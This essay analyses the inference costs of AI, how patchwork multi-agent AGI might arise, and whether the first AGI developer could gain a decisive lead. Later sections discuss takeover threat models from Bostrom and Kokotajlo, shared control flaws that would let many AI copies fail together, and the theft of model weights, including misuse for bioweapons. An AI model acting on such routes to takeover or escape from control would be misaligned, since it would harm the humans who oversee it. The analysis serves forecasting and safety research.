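The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 20,000 tokens, for a total of 20 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons for 200,000 tokens to answer the same question, for a total of 40 cents. The cost of an answer has doubled even though the price per token fell by 80%.

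Token use has in fact grown enormously. Ord estimates that AI systems came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task over seven years, or roughly five times as many each year. Token prices would have had to fall fivefold a year just to keep the cost of a task constant. (The tasks also became much longer and more valuable, so this does not mean that customers got nothing for the extra tokens.)

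The cost of a task can also fall while token prices rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each token evidently cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost was a third as large.

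Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but his data could not show whether it was rising or falling, so the per-token decline he found is not evidence that finished work became cheaper. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His series also included just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. He therefore warns that his result can't be used to test Epoch AI's claim of a rapid decline.

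### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples. In December 2024, OpenAI ran a preview version of o3 on it with a very large amount of inference, at a cost that Gundlach and colleagues put at about $3,000 per task. By March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, higher than o3, for $0.52 per task. The ARC Prize Foundation has verified this result. The cost had fallen nearly 6,000-fold in about 15 months, or around a thousandfold a year.

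At that rate, an AGI that cost ten times as much as a human would reach parity in four months. But there are good reasons not to apply the rate to AGI. One is that the starting price was for an extravagant way of using the model. More inference usually helps less as a score approaches its maximum. On a mathematics test that OpenAI used for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. Suppose that near the top, a factor of ten adds only 3 points. A new model that scores 6 points higher at every budget then cuts the cost of matching the old model's score by a factor of 1.6 in the middle of the range, but by a factor of 100 near the top, where results are most expensive.

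A model's score on a well-known test can also rise without an equal rise in general ability, because developers can train on similar puzzles or the test questions can leak into the training data. A high score at low cost on one test may be a poor guide to performance on another. In the month when a model could solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about 50 cents each, far less than before, no frontier system scored above 0.5% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3.

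Zhu's work gives some idea of how large this distortion might be. He examined the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale, looking for tests on which newer models did better than their overall ability would predict. Of the nine he could check, six showed a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold. In a version that treated the capability scores as exact, it reduced the estimate from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Studies that follow individual benchmarks might be more exposed to this problem, because they don't average over dozens of tests.

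### Where the savings come from

Developers make AI cheaper in several ways. In distillation, a large model writes solutions and a smaller model, which uses less compute per token, learns to imitate them. Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Other improvements leave the model's answers largely unchanged. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Compressing the KV cache lets each chip serve more copies of the model.

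Chips contribute less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. This may understate the benefit for running models, because running them depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

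Prices can also fall because developers accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate this from technical progress by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Their prices fell somewhat more slowly than those of closed models, which suggests that shrinking margins explain part of the overall decline. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, the researchers attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, which they take to include distillation and better training data.

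Only the technical part of the decline increases how many copies a given set of chips can run. If a developer halves its prices by giving up profit, customers can afford twice as many AI workers, but the chips can't run any more of them. Together, a threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.3-fold gain from chips cut costs about fourfold a year, which would bring an AGI from ten times human cost down to human cost in about 20 months. This fourfold rate seems a better guide to a developer's own costs than the 5- to 10-fold fall in prices.

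Anthropic's margin, however, widened so much in the year to mid-2026 that its estimated serving costs must have fallen almost six times as far as its prices. A different mix of products may explain some of that change, but the wider margin is still evidence against the idea that AI is getting cheaper mainly because companies are selling it at a loss.

Several estimates of efficiency progress are close to threefold a year, but they measure different things:

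- **Training.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level falls about threefold a year. By the usual rule for scaling models, a threefold saving in training compute comes with a model about 1.7 times smaller. This alone would therefore cut running costs by only 1.7-fold.
- **Running models.** The threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues concerns the compute needed to perform a task with a finished model. It relies on prices, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a model uses.
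- **Energy.** Gundlach and colleagues also cite measurements of a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency from better models between 2023 and 2025. Spread over two years, that is about 1.8-fold a year.

### The dispute between Epoch AI and Ord

Ord doubts that falling prices will remove the burden of inference scaling. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, reinforcement learning improves models mostly by enabling them to make good use of longer reasoning, which customers have to pay for every time. Getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning alone would be extremely expensive. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from the same increase in inference. Ord concludes that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement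 learning.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often come with longer and more expensive reasoning, but thinks each ability quickly becomes cheap. In its example, an AI can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's data on the cost of agents included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show this decline. Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and a better training method might improve the returns considerably. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one, although the study used a much smaller scale than o1.

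Epoch AI is right that the cost of a fixed ability falls, and Ord is right that the best available ability keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, if the best system costs $100 per task this year, matching its ability next year might cost $10 to $20, while the new best system would cost $300 to $1,800. On the science benchmark, about half of the apparent progress over time was associated with higher spending on inference.

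Ord's trend affects how expensive the first AGI will be when it arrives, and Epoch AI's trend affects how long it stays that expensive.

Ord also argues that customers' budgets limit how far inference can grow. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and few could pay $1,000 a day for a system that used 1,000 times as much inference. In his view, developers may soon have to wait for costs to fall before they can increase inference much further. This argument is more convincing for consumers than for businesses, as he partly concedes. A company could reasonably pay 1,000 times more for a system that completes a month-long project than for one that answers a question.

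### Whether past rates would apply to AGI

A newly achieved ability usually gets cheaper faster than an old one. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily between those values, the cost would fall tenfold in about 7 months and a hundredfold in about 16. At a constant 13-fold a year, those drops would take 11 and 22 months. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on the science benchmark, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

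The first AGI might therefore become affordable faster than average rates suggest, especially if it used huge amounts of inference that its developer had not yet tried to reduce. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. To the extent that shrinking premiums explain the early fall in prices, a similar fall would make AGI cheaper without allowing more copies to run.

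The cost of AGI could also fall more slowly. When GPT-5.6 Luna matched the older score for a fraction of a cent, OpenAI already had much more capable models that it could distil into a cheap one. The developer of the first AGI would have no stronger system to distil. It could still train smaller models on the AGI's work, but they might lose some of the generality that made the original valuable. Epoch AI acknowledges that very small models may never become good general agents, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Benchmarks may not reveal this brittleness, because their questions are usually short and similar to one another.

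Long tasks are a further problem if an agent's cost rises much faster than the length of the task. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 was no longer cheaper than an engineer on tasks of about two hours. If its cost kept growing exponentially with task length, making every token ten times cheaper would only move the break-even point from two hours to about three. To compete on tasks that take weeks, a system has to become more reliable as well as cheaper. An AGI would by definition be able to do such tasks, but if it needed a vast number of retries, token prices would have to fall enough to make up for them.

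Some of the cost of AI work is also not for compute. Suppose an hour of expert-level work by AI costs $3,000, of which $150 pays for human checking that does not get cheaper. If the rest falls tenfold a year, the total takes about 15 months to reach a human expert's hourly wage of $300, instead of the 12 months it would take if the whole cost fell at that rate. If checking costs $300, the total stays above the expert's wage however cheap compute becomes.

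## Whether many weaker systems can replace a stronger one

An employer who finds the best AI system too expensive can wait for its price to fall, or run many copies of a cheaper, weaker system. Most estimates of the number of AI workers assume that the weaker system is good enough, because they treat a thousand systems that each achieve a thousandth of what an expert does as equal to one expert. This assumption holds for translating a thousand letters, but not for a problem that none of the thousand systems could solve.

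### Finnveden's case for numbers

Finnveden uses his estimate of at least 20 million tokens a second to argue that abundant AI will transform research while individual systems are still mediocre or specialised, before any of them is broadly better than human experts. If 10,000 people were doing AI research at any moment, and each token were worth one second of a researcher's thinking, AI would contribute 2,000 times as much as all of them together. AI would therefore have matched their combined contribution much earlier, when a token was worth only a 2,000th of a researcher's second.

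Finnveden suggests several ways for quantity to make up for quality. A system might think for far longer than a skilled person would need, split a problem into small parts for other systems to handle, or generate a huge number of solutions and keep the best. A user who saw only the result might mistake the whole arrangement for one very clever AI. He also thinks the arrangement would be easier to supervise than a single brilliant system with the same output, because people could follow each small step.

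In a footnote, he admits that the argument for a gradual takeoff depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, the same token count supports an abrupt takeoff, because people will keep doing most of the research until AI systems finally "get it" and then overtake them by a huge margin.

Reasoning models have since made it harder to distinguish many weak systems from one strong system, because using more tokens can improve the quality of their work as well as increase the quantity. Finnveden later accepted that "many mediocre or specialized AIs" might be a poor summary of such systems, but he thought much of their reasoning could still be mediocre thinking that adds up to something better.

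### First-year students and Alec Radford

Tadepalli (2026) takes the opposing view in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Economists often represent all research effort as a single total, in which enough unproductive researchers equal one productive researcher. On this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, research consists of many complementary tasks, so extra AI copies speed up the tasks AI can do, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress.

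The example is persuasive for a task such as choosing which idea to pursue, because a student who can't think of a good idea may not recognise one on another student's list either. It is less persuasive for running experiments or cleaning data, where a thousand careful students could do far more than one outstanding researcher. Finnveden and Tadepalli could therefore each be right about different parts of the same project.

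| Work | Do numbers help? |
|---|---|
| Translating an archive | Yes, because each document is a separate job |
| Finding a proof that a computer can check | Yes, if each attempt has some chance of success |
| Choosing a research direction | Little, because judging proposals takes nearly as much skill as writing a good one |
| Negotiating a contract | Little, because there is only one attempt |
| A long calculation in which each step needs the last one's result | Little, although a faster system would help |

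### The cost of checking

Suppose a strong system charges $3,000 to attempt a task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a weak one charges $3 and succeeds 1% of the time. Someone checks each answer, and the system tries again until it gets one right. If attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, the expected cost of a correct answer is again the cost of one attempt and its check, divided by the chance of success:

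| Cost of checking an answer | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,333 | $300 |
| $1 | $3,334 | $400 |
| $100 | $3,444 | $10,300 |

The weak system is about eleven times cheaper than the strong one when checking is free and about eight times cheaper when each check costs $1. When a check costs $100, the strong system is three times cheaper, because somebody has to read an average of 100 answers from the weak one. At that price, the strong system would still be cheaper even if the weak one were free to run. The two systems cost the same when a check costs about $31, or roughly a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

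Checking errors harm the weak system more than the strong one. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the weak system produces on average one correct answer and 99 wrong ones. The checker accepts the correct answer and about one wrong one, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. For the strong system, only about one accepted answer in 900 is wrong.

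Retrying also helps much less if failures are correlated. In the extreme case, the weak system always succeeds on 1% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so a second attempt at the same task adds nothing, however cheap it is.

In a less extreme case, the weak system has a 10% chance of success per attempt on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but nobody knows in advance which tasks it can do. If checking is free and the strong system's failures remain independent, the cheapest policy is to give the weak system up to 24 attempts at each task before turning to the strong one. The weak system then solves about 9% of the tasks, and the average cost is about $3,090 per task. That is only 7% less than using the strong system for everything, compared with a 91% saving if the weak system's failures were also independent.

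GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems looked more like the correlated case, since it solved a few problems repeatedly and failed every time on most. An employer could reduce the correlation by using several different weak models, if they fail on different tasks.

Dividing the work can help much more than repeating it. Suppose the task has ten equal steps and the weak system gets each one right 63% of the time. It completes all ten correctly only about 1% of the time, as before. But if somebody can check each step separately, the system only has to repeat the steps that fail. It then needs about 16 steps in total, counting repeats, at 30 cents each, so a correct result costs about $5 instead of $300. Even if every check cost $100, the total would be about $1,600, half the price of the strong system.

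These savings depend on finding a way to divide the task. Someone must know what the steps are and how to check each one, and this may be the part that requires a stronger system. In that case, using one expensive system to plan and many cheap ones to carry out the steps could work better than using only one kind.

### The price ladder in late 2026

Developers already sell systems of several strengths at very different prices. The table gives list prices per million tokens, mostly from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The price of Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and the price of GPT-6 Luna comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

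| Developer | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, from December | $4 | $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $4.50 |

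OpenAI has the widest price gap between its models, with Astra costing 80 times as much per token as Luna. Its middle tier has improved the fastest. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and claimed that it nearly matched Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the token price.

OpenAI's own test results mostly support the claim. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol equalled Astra on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of operating a computer, Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra kept its lead on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, with a score of 68.1%. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* gives the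 average cost per task on that test as $5.47 for Sol and $23.80 for Astra. Astra also failed less often in a stress test of safe computer use, at 2.4% against 4.3%. Woolf, who has used both models, found their performance comparable.

Sol's results compare one Sol with one Astra. They show that a single copy of a cheaper model can come close to a stronger one on many tasks, but not that many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one. Testing that assumption, which the headcounts rely on, would mean giving 80 copies of Luna the combined budget of one Astra on problems that Luna normally fails.

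Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list prices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable, but not Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, which probably widened the cost gap.

An agent also rereads its earlier work at every turn, and developers charge a lower "cached" rate for this. According to Woolf, this rereading accounts for 96% to 99% of coding agents' token expenditure. GPT-6.1 Sol's cached rate was a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's, so the cost gap between them on long tasks could be wider than the fivefold difference in their standard prices.

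The cost gaps between Google's models are much smaller. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports Google's estimate that a task on Neon, at its default setting, costs 32% less than on the flagship Carbon. But Neon ranks first on a coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so a company's most expensive model is not always its best one for a particular job.

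### Which work goes to which system

Some customers use a router, a program that decides which requests need an expensive model and sends the rest to cheaper ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that routing saves money because models differ much more in price than in quality on most requests. Small and mid-size models match the best ones on simple classification, extracting information, short answers and filling in templates. They fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous or deliberately misleading requests, and specialist tasks unlike their training data.

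The saving depends on the price ratio between the models and on the share of requests that need the expensive one. If the expensive model costs r times as much per request and a share s of requests need it, a perfect router reduces the total cost to this fraction of its former level:

**s + (1 − s) ÷ r**

If the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, which is about the spread in the paper's hypothetical prices, a customer who needs the expensive model for 10% of requests pays 13.6% of what it would cost to use it for all of them. Making the cheap model ten times cheaper only reduces this to 10.4%, because the difficult requests then account for nearly all the spending. A customer who needs the expensive model for half of the requests pays 52%. Real routers save less because they sometimes misjudge how difficult a request is.

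Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, suggests dividing work among OpenAI's models, with Luna for routine extraction and summaries, Sol for recurring coding and agent work, and Astra for the hardest jobs. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter and finds a similar pattern, with users sending light tasks to cheap, fast models and complex work to premium ones. Businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists and developers running automated processes are very sensitive to cost.

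A strong model can be a worse choice for an easy task even when price is no obstacle. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a programmer's account of asking Claude Fable to fix a simple fault in a user interface. Fable built its own framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better.

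Spending patterns give some evidence of how far buyers treat weak and strong systems as substitutes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that no single model dominated across uses, and that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet the study also found that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30% (quoted in the blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*). If buyers cared only about benchmark ability per dollar, that share should have been far higher. Reliability, speed and the trouble of switching evidently matter too.

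Many firms have also used falling prices to switch to better models instead of buying many more tokens from the ones they already used. The intelligence score of the median token in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, according to a later version of the same research quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. This favours Tadepalli's side of the dispute, but only weakly, because a firm may prefer the stronger model simply to avoid paying people to check and repair the weaker one's work.

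It is less clear how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues tentatively estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, which leaves total spending almost unchanged. *State of AI* describes demand as inelastic overall, meaning that use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, but reports that total use of some cheap models rose sharply after their prices fell. The long-run response could differ from both findings because firms need time to reorganise their work.

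Routing easier work to weaker systems could increase the number of jobs the first AGI can cover. If only a tenth of each expert's work required the AGI and cheap systems could handle the rest, the budget that pays for Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents could cover the hard parts of nearly 200,000 jobs. The AGI's high price would then matter less, so its arrival might have a larger immediate effect than the number of copies alone would imply. If the hard and easy parts of a job are too closely connected to separate, the estimate stays near 20,000.

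### General ability in a group of agents

Several weaker systems might together achieve what none could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of specialised agents, which it calls a "patchwork AGI". No single agent would be an AGI, but they would pass each task to whichever agent had the right skill or tools.

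In one example, a network of agents produces a financial report that no member could have produced alone. One agent takes charge and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary.

The argument for expecting such networks is mainly economic. Tomašev and colleagues think a single frontier model is too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support a large variety of agents and programs to coordinate them. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and people mostly direct and verify the work.

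The market in 2026 only partly resembles this. Neon can direct several copies of the cheaper Hydrogen and divide a project among them, but both are general models from the same developer. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, though most still relied mainly on one. A general model that costs a little more can be the better choice if it spares the firm from connecting ten specialized ones.

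A network also can't do a task that none of its members can do alone unless it can break the task into parts they can do. This works for a financial report because people already know what its parts are. It may not work for the research Tadepalli has in mind, where nobody has yet worked out the parts. Tomašev and colleagues respond that agents can also reframe a task or collaborate on it, and that a group can do things none of its members could do alone, as a research institution does, though a research institution usually has some outstanding researchers.

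### What the first AGI would then be

If a patchwork of specialised agents comes first, the date of the first AGI depends on whether the group counts as one system. Suppose three agents can together do nearly all cognitive work by 2030, but no single model can until 2033. Someone who tests models one at a time will date AGI three years later than someone who tests networks. By 2033 the network may already have transformed much of the economy, and the first single model that can do the same work might only do it more cheaply.

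Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They warn that there may be no clear moment of arrival and propose tracking how quickly the abilities of such groups grow. This test depends mostly on the breadth of those abilities, since four agents writing a financial report already meet its other requirements.

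The accounting rule still works for a patchwork of agents, but the compute per worker must include every agent involved in the job, including those that coordinate and check the work. Suppose a job takes 1 million tokens from one agent and 10,000 from another that uses 100 times as much compute per token. Both agents then use the same amount of compute, so counting only the first would overstate the number of complete workers by a factor of two.

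A patchwork could emerge gradually, as agents acquire skills one by one. It could also emerge suddenly, if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing work among existing agents. Companies might already be running millions of those agents by then, so the new AGI would start with a large workforce. This resembles the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described, except that the surplus would include working agents as well as chips.

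Some members of the network might be human. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks. They acknowledge that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, because a group with enough human help can do almost anything. A shortage of these human specialists could also limit the number of copies, as a shortage of supervisors could.

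## How far ahead of its rivals the first AGI is

Power is spread among developers only if several of them have their own independent AGI, no matter how many copies are running. If one developer runs ten million copies of its AGI, it decides what all of them do. If five developers have each built their own AGI and run two million copies apiece, the total is still ten million, but each developer has to take the other four into account.

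Renting out copies falls somewhere in between. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to another chapter of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) notes that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without dominating anyone, because different people control them and they do not act as a unit. The developer keeps some power, since it can cut off a customer or reserve the best version for itself.

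Copies also share weaknesses. Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that AIs built from one template may all have the same flaw in their controls. Having many of them would then be no safeguard, because they could all fail together. Even AIs from separate developers could share a flaw if they were built from the same published code.

### Decisive strategic advantage

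Bostrom calls a lead "decisive" if it gives a project enough technological and other advantages to dominate the whole world. According to Grace, he argues that the leading project in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A project with a four-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its nearest rival began, but if takeoff lasted five years, the two projects would overlap for nearly all of that time.

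A rival may be too late even if it starts before the leader finishes. Suppose two projects follow the same path four months apart. If their abilities, on some suitable scale, double every year, the leader is always about 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if every week, more than 100,000 times.

In an objection he contributed to Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells it or gets overtaken, because the rest of the world does far more research. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. That figure is now out of date because AI companies have grown. A developer spending $50 billion a year, as OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, would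 need only a 200-fold increase to reach the same total. Christiano also thought that governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than to let it take over, and the growth of AI companies does not weaken that point.

### What a four-month lead is worth

One project might dominate even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months when it is 100 times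 faster.

| Speed of progress, compared with the Industrial Revolution | A four-month lead is worth | Lead needed to match 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 months | 30 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 10 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 33 years | 3.6 months |

On this reasoning, a four-month lead would be decisive only near the top of Christiano's range. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over, though he acknowledged that he was not a historian.

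The table assumes that a four-month lead is still four months long after progress speeds up. Kokotajlo later decided that this was his big mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose each project gains ten ideas a month and the leader is 40 ideas ahead, a four-month lead. If shared discoveries then raise everyone's pace to 100 ideas a month, the leader is still 40 ideas ahead, but the rival can cover them in 12 days.

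The lead would last if each project made all its own discoveries and kept them secret. The rival would then follow the same path four months behind, and by the time both were gaining 100 ideas a month, the rival would be 400 ideas behind. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely takeoff is distributed, the less likely it is to give anyone a decisive advantage. But he also guessed that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain such an advantage.

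His original essay assumed that the leader could live on investors' money for about five years while keeping its discoveries secret. That looks harder now that leading developers take in billions of dollars from customers and spend billions on chips. However, a company can earn revenue by selling access to a model while keeping secret how it made the model.

Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it hard to share across a coalition, and that a successful coalition would be just another project. His second reply seems weak, because a coalition of twenty countries might well dominate the world but would leave power much more widely spread than a single company would.

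A lead is useful even to a developer with no wish to dominate anyone, because it gives time for safety work. Bostrom imagines an AI that needs six more months of work on its controls after everything else is finished. If a developer with a four-month lead does this work, it ends up two months behind a rival that skips it. A developer can also lose its lead by using safety measures that reduce performance, such as a control method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. If many developers are close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

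### Measured gaps

The most regular measurements compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, up from its earlier estimate of three months, or about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

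These two ways of expressing the gap do not quite agree. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, closing an 8-point gap would take more than six months. The mismatch may come from how analysts count a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page, measures the time between each open model's release and that of the first closed model to score as well. By this method, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, because its score of 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis matched that of GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody knew how long an open model would take to reach that.

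The gap also depends on the task. It is about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The private benchmarks may overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly.

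A model that lags by several months can still be good enough for many buyers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

The best developer's lead over the second best is probably shorter than the open-weight gap. In mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 within six weeks. Rankings on different tests are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that any one company was four months ahead of all the others throughout 2026.

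All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a closed developer uses its best model internally for three months before release, while an open developer publishes immediately, a measured gap of four months is actually seven. Two closed developers that look level may also be far apart if one of them is holding back a much better system. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that companies could substantially improve their leading models without anyone outside knowing, particularly if they use large amounts of inference to train successors. The European Union's AI Act would not necessarily reveal this, because, according to the same paper, its training-compute threshold requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. The public figures are therefore a poor guide to the lead just after somebody has built an AGI and before anyone has announced it,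 which is when the lead would matter most.

### How running costs change a lead

A model's weights are the numerical values of its parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. How much this helps a thief depends on the running cost. A thief who can spend $1 million a day on computing could keep about 14 copies of a stolen AGI running at $3,000 an hour each, the cost in Greenblatt's example, or about 42,000 at $1 an hour each.

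Ord argued in early 2025 that inference scaling makes it less important to protect weights, because the training cost saved by stealing them is small compared with the cost of running the model at any large scale. In his later technical report, he says only that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat", and he notes an exception. Someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon, does not need thousands of copies. They could use a huge amount of inference on those tasks alone, and more models would then be capable enough to be dangerous.

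Also, high running costs only delay the spread of a stolen model. If costs fell tenfold in a year, the thief could run about 140 copies instead of 14 on the same budget. A cheap AGI could spread much faster. A single leak would give every organisation with suitable chips a large workforce, and the developer's four-month lead would end that day.

Once several developers have the same model, how many copies each can run depends on how many chips it owns or rents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, so it could have run nearly three times as many copies of a shared model. Bostrom argues that openness in general has this effect, because if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in compute and data. He thinks this would bring influence over AI closer to the existing distribution of wealth and power. A secret breakthrough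 could more easily give a small group control, because such a group would find it harder to buy most of the world's chips than to have one crucial idea.

Running costs also affect what the leader can do before its rivals catch up. Suppose the first AGI costs ten times as much as a human expert and its cost falls tenfold a year. After four months, it still costs more than four times as much as the expert. If a rival arrives then, the leader will have had little chance to sell its AGI as ordinary labour, although it may have used a few copies on problems where price hardly matters. If the AGI is cheaper than people from the start, the leader instead has four months when only it can run millions of profitable workers.

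### Whether the advantage shrinks as models improve

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the richest developers' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep increasing their spending much faster than anyone else. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

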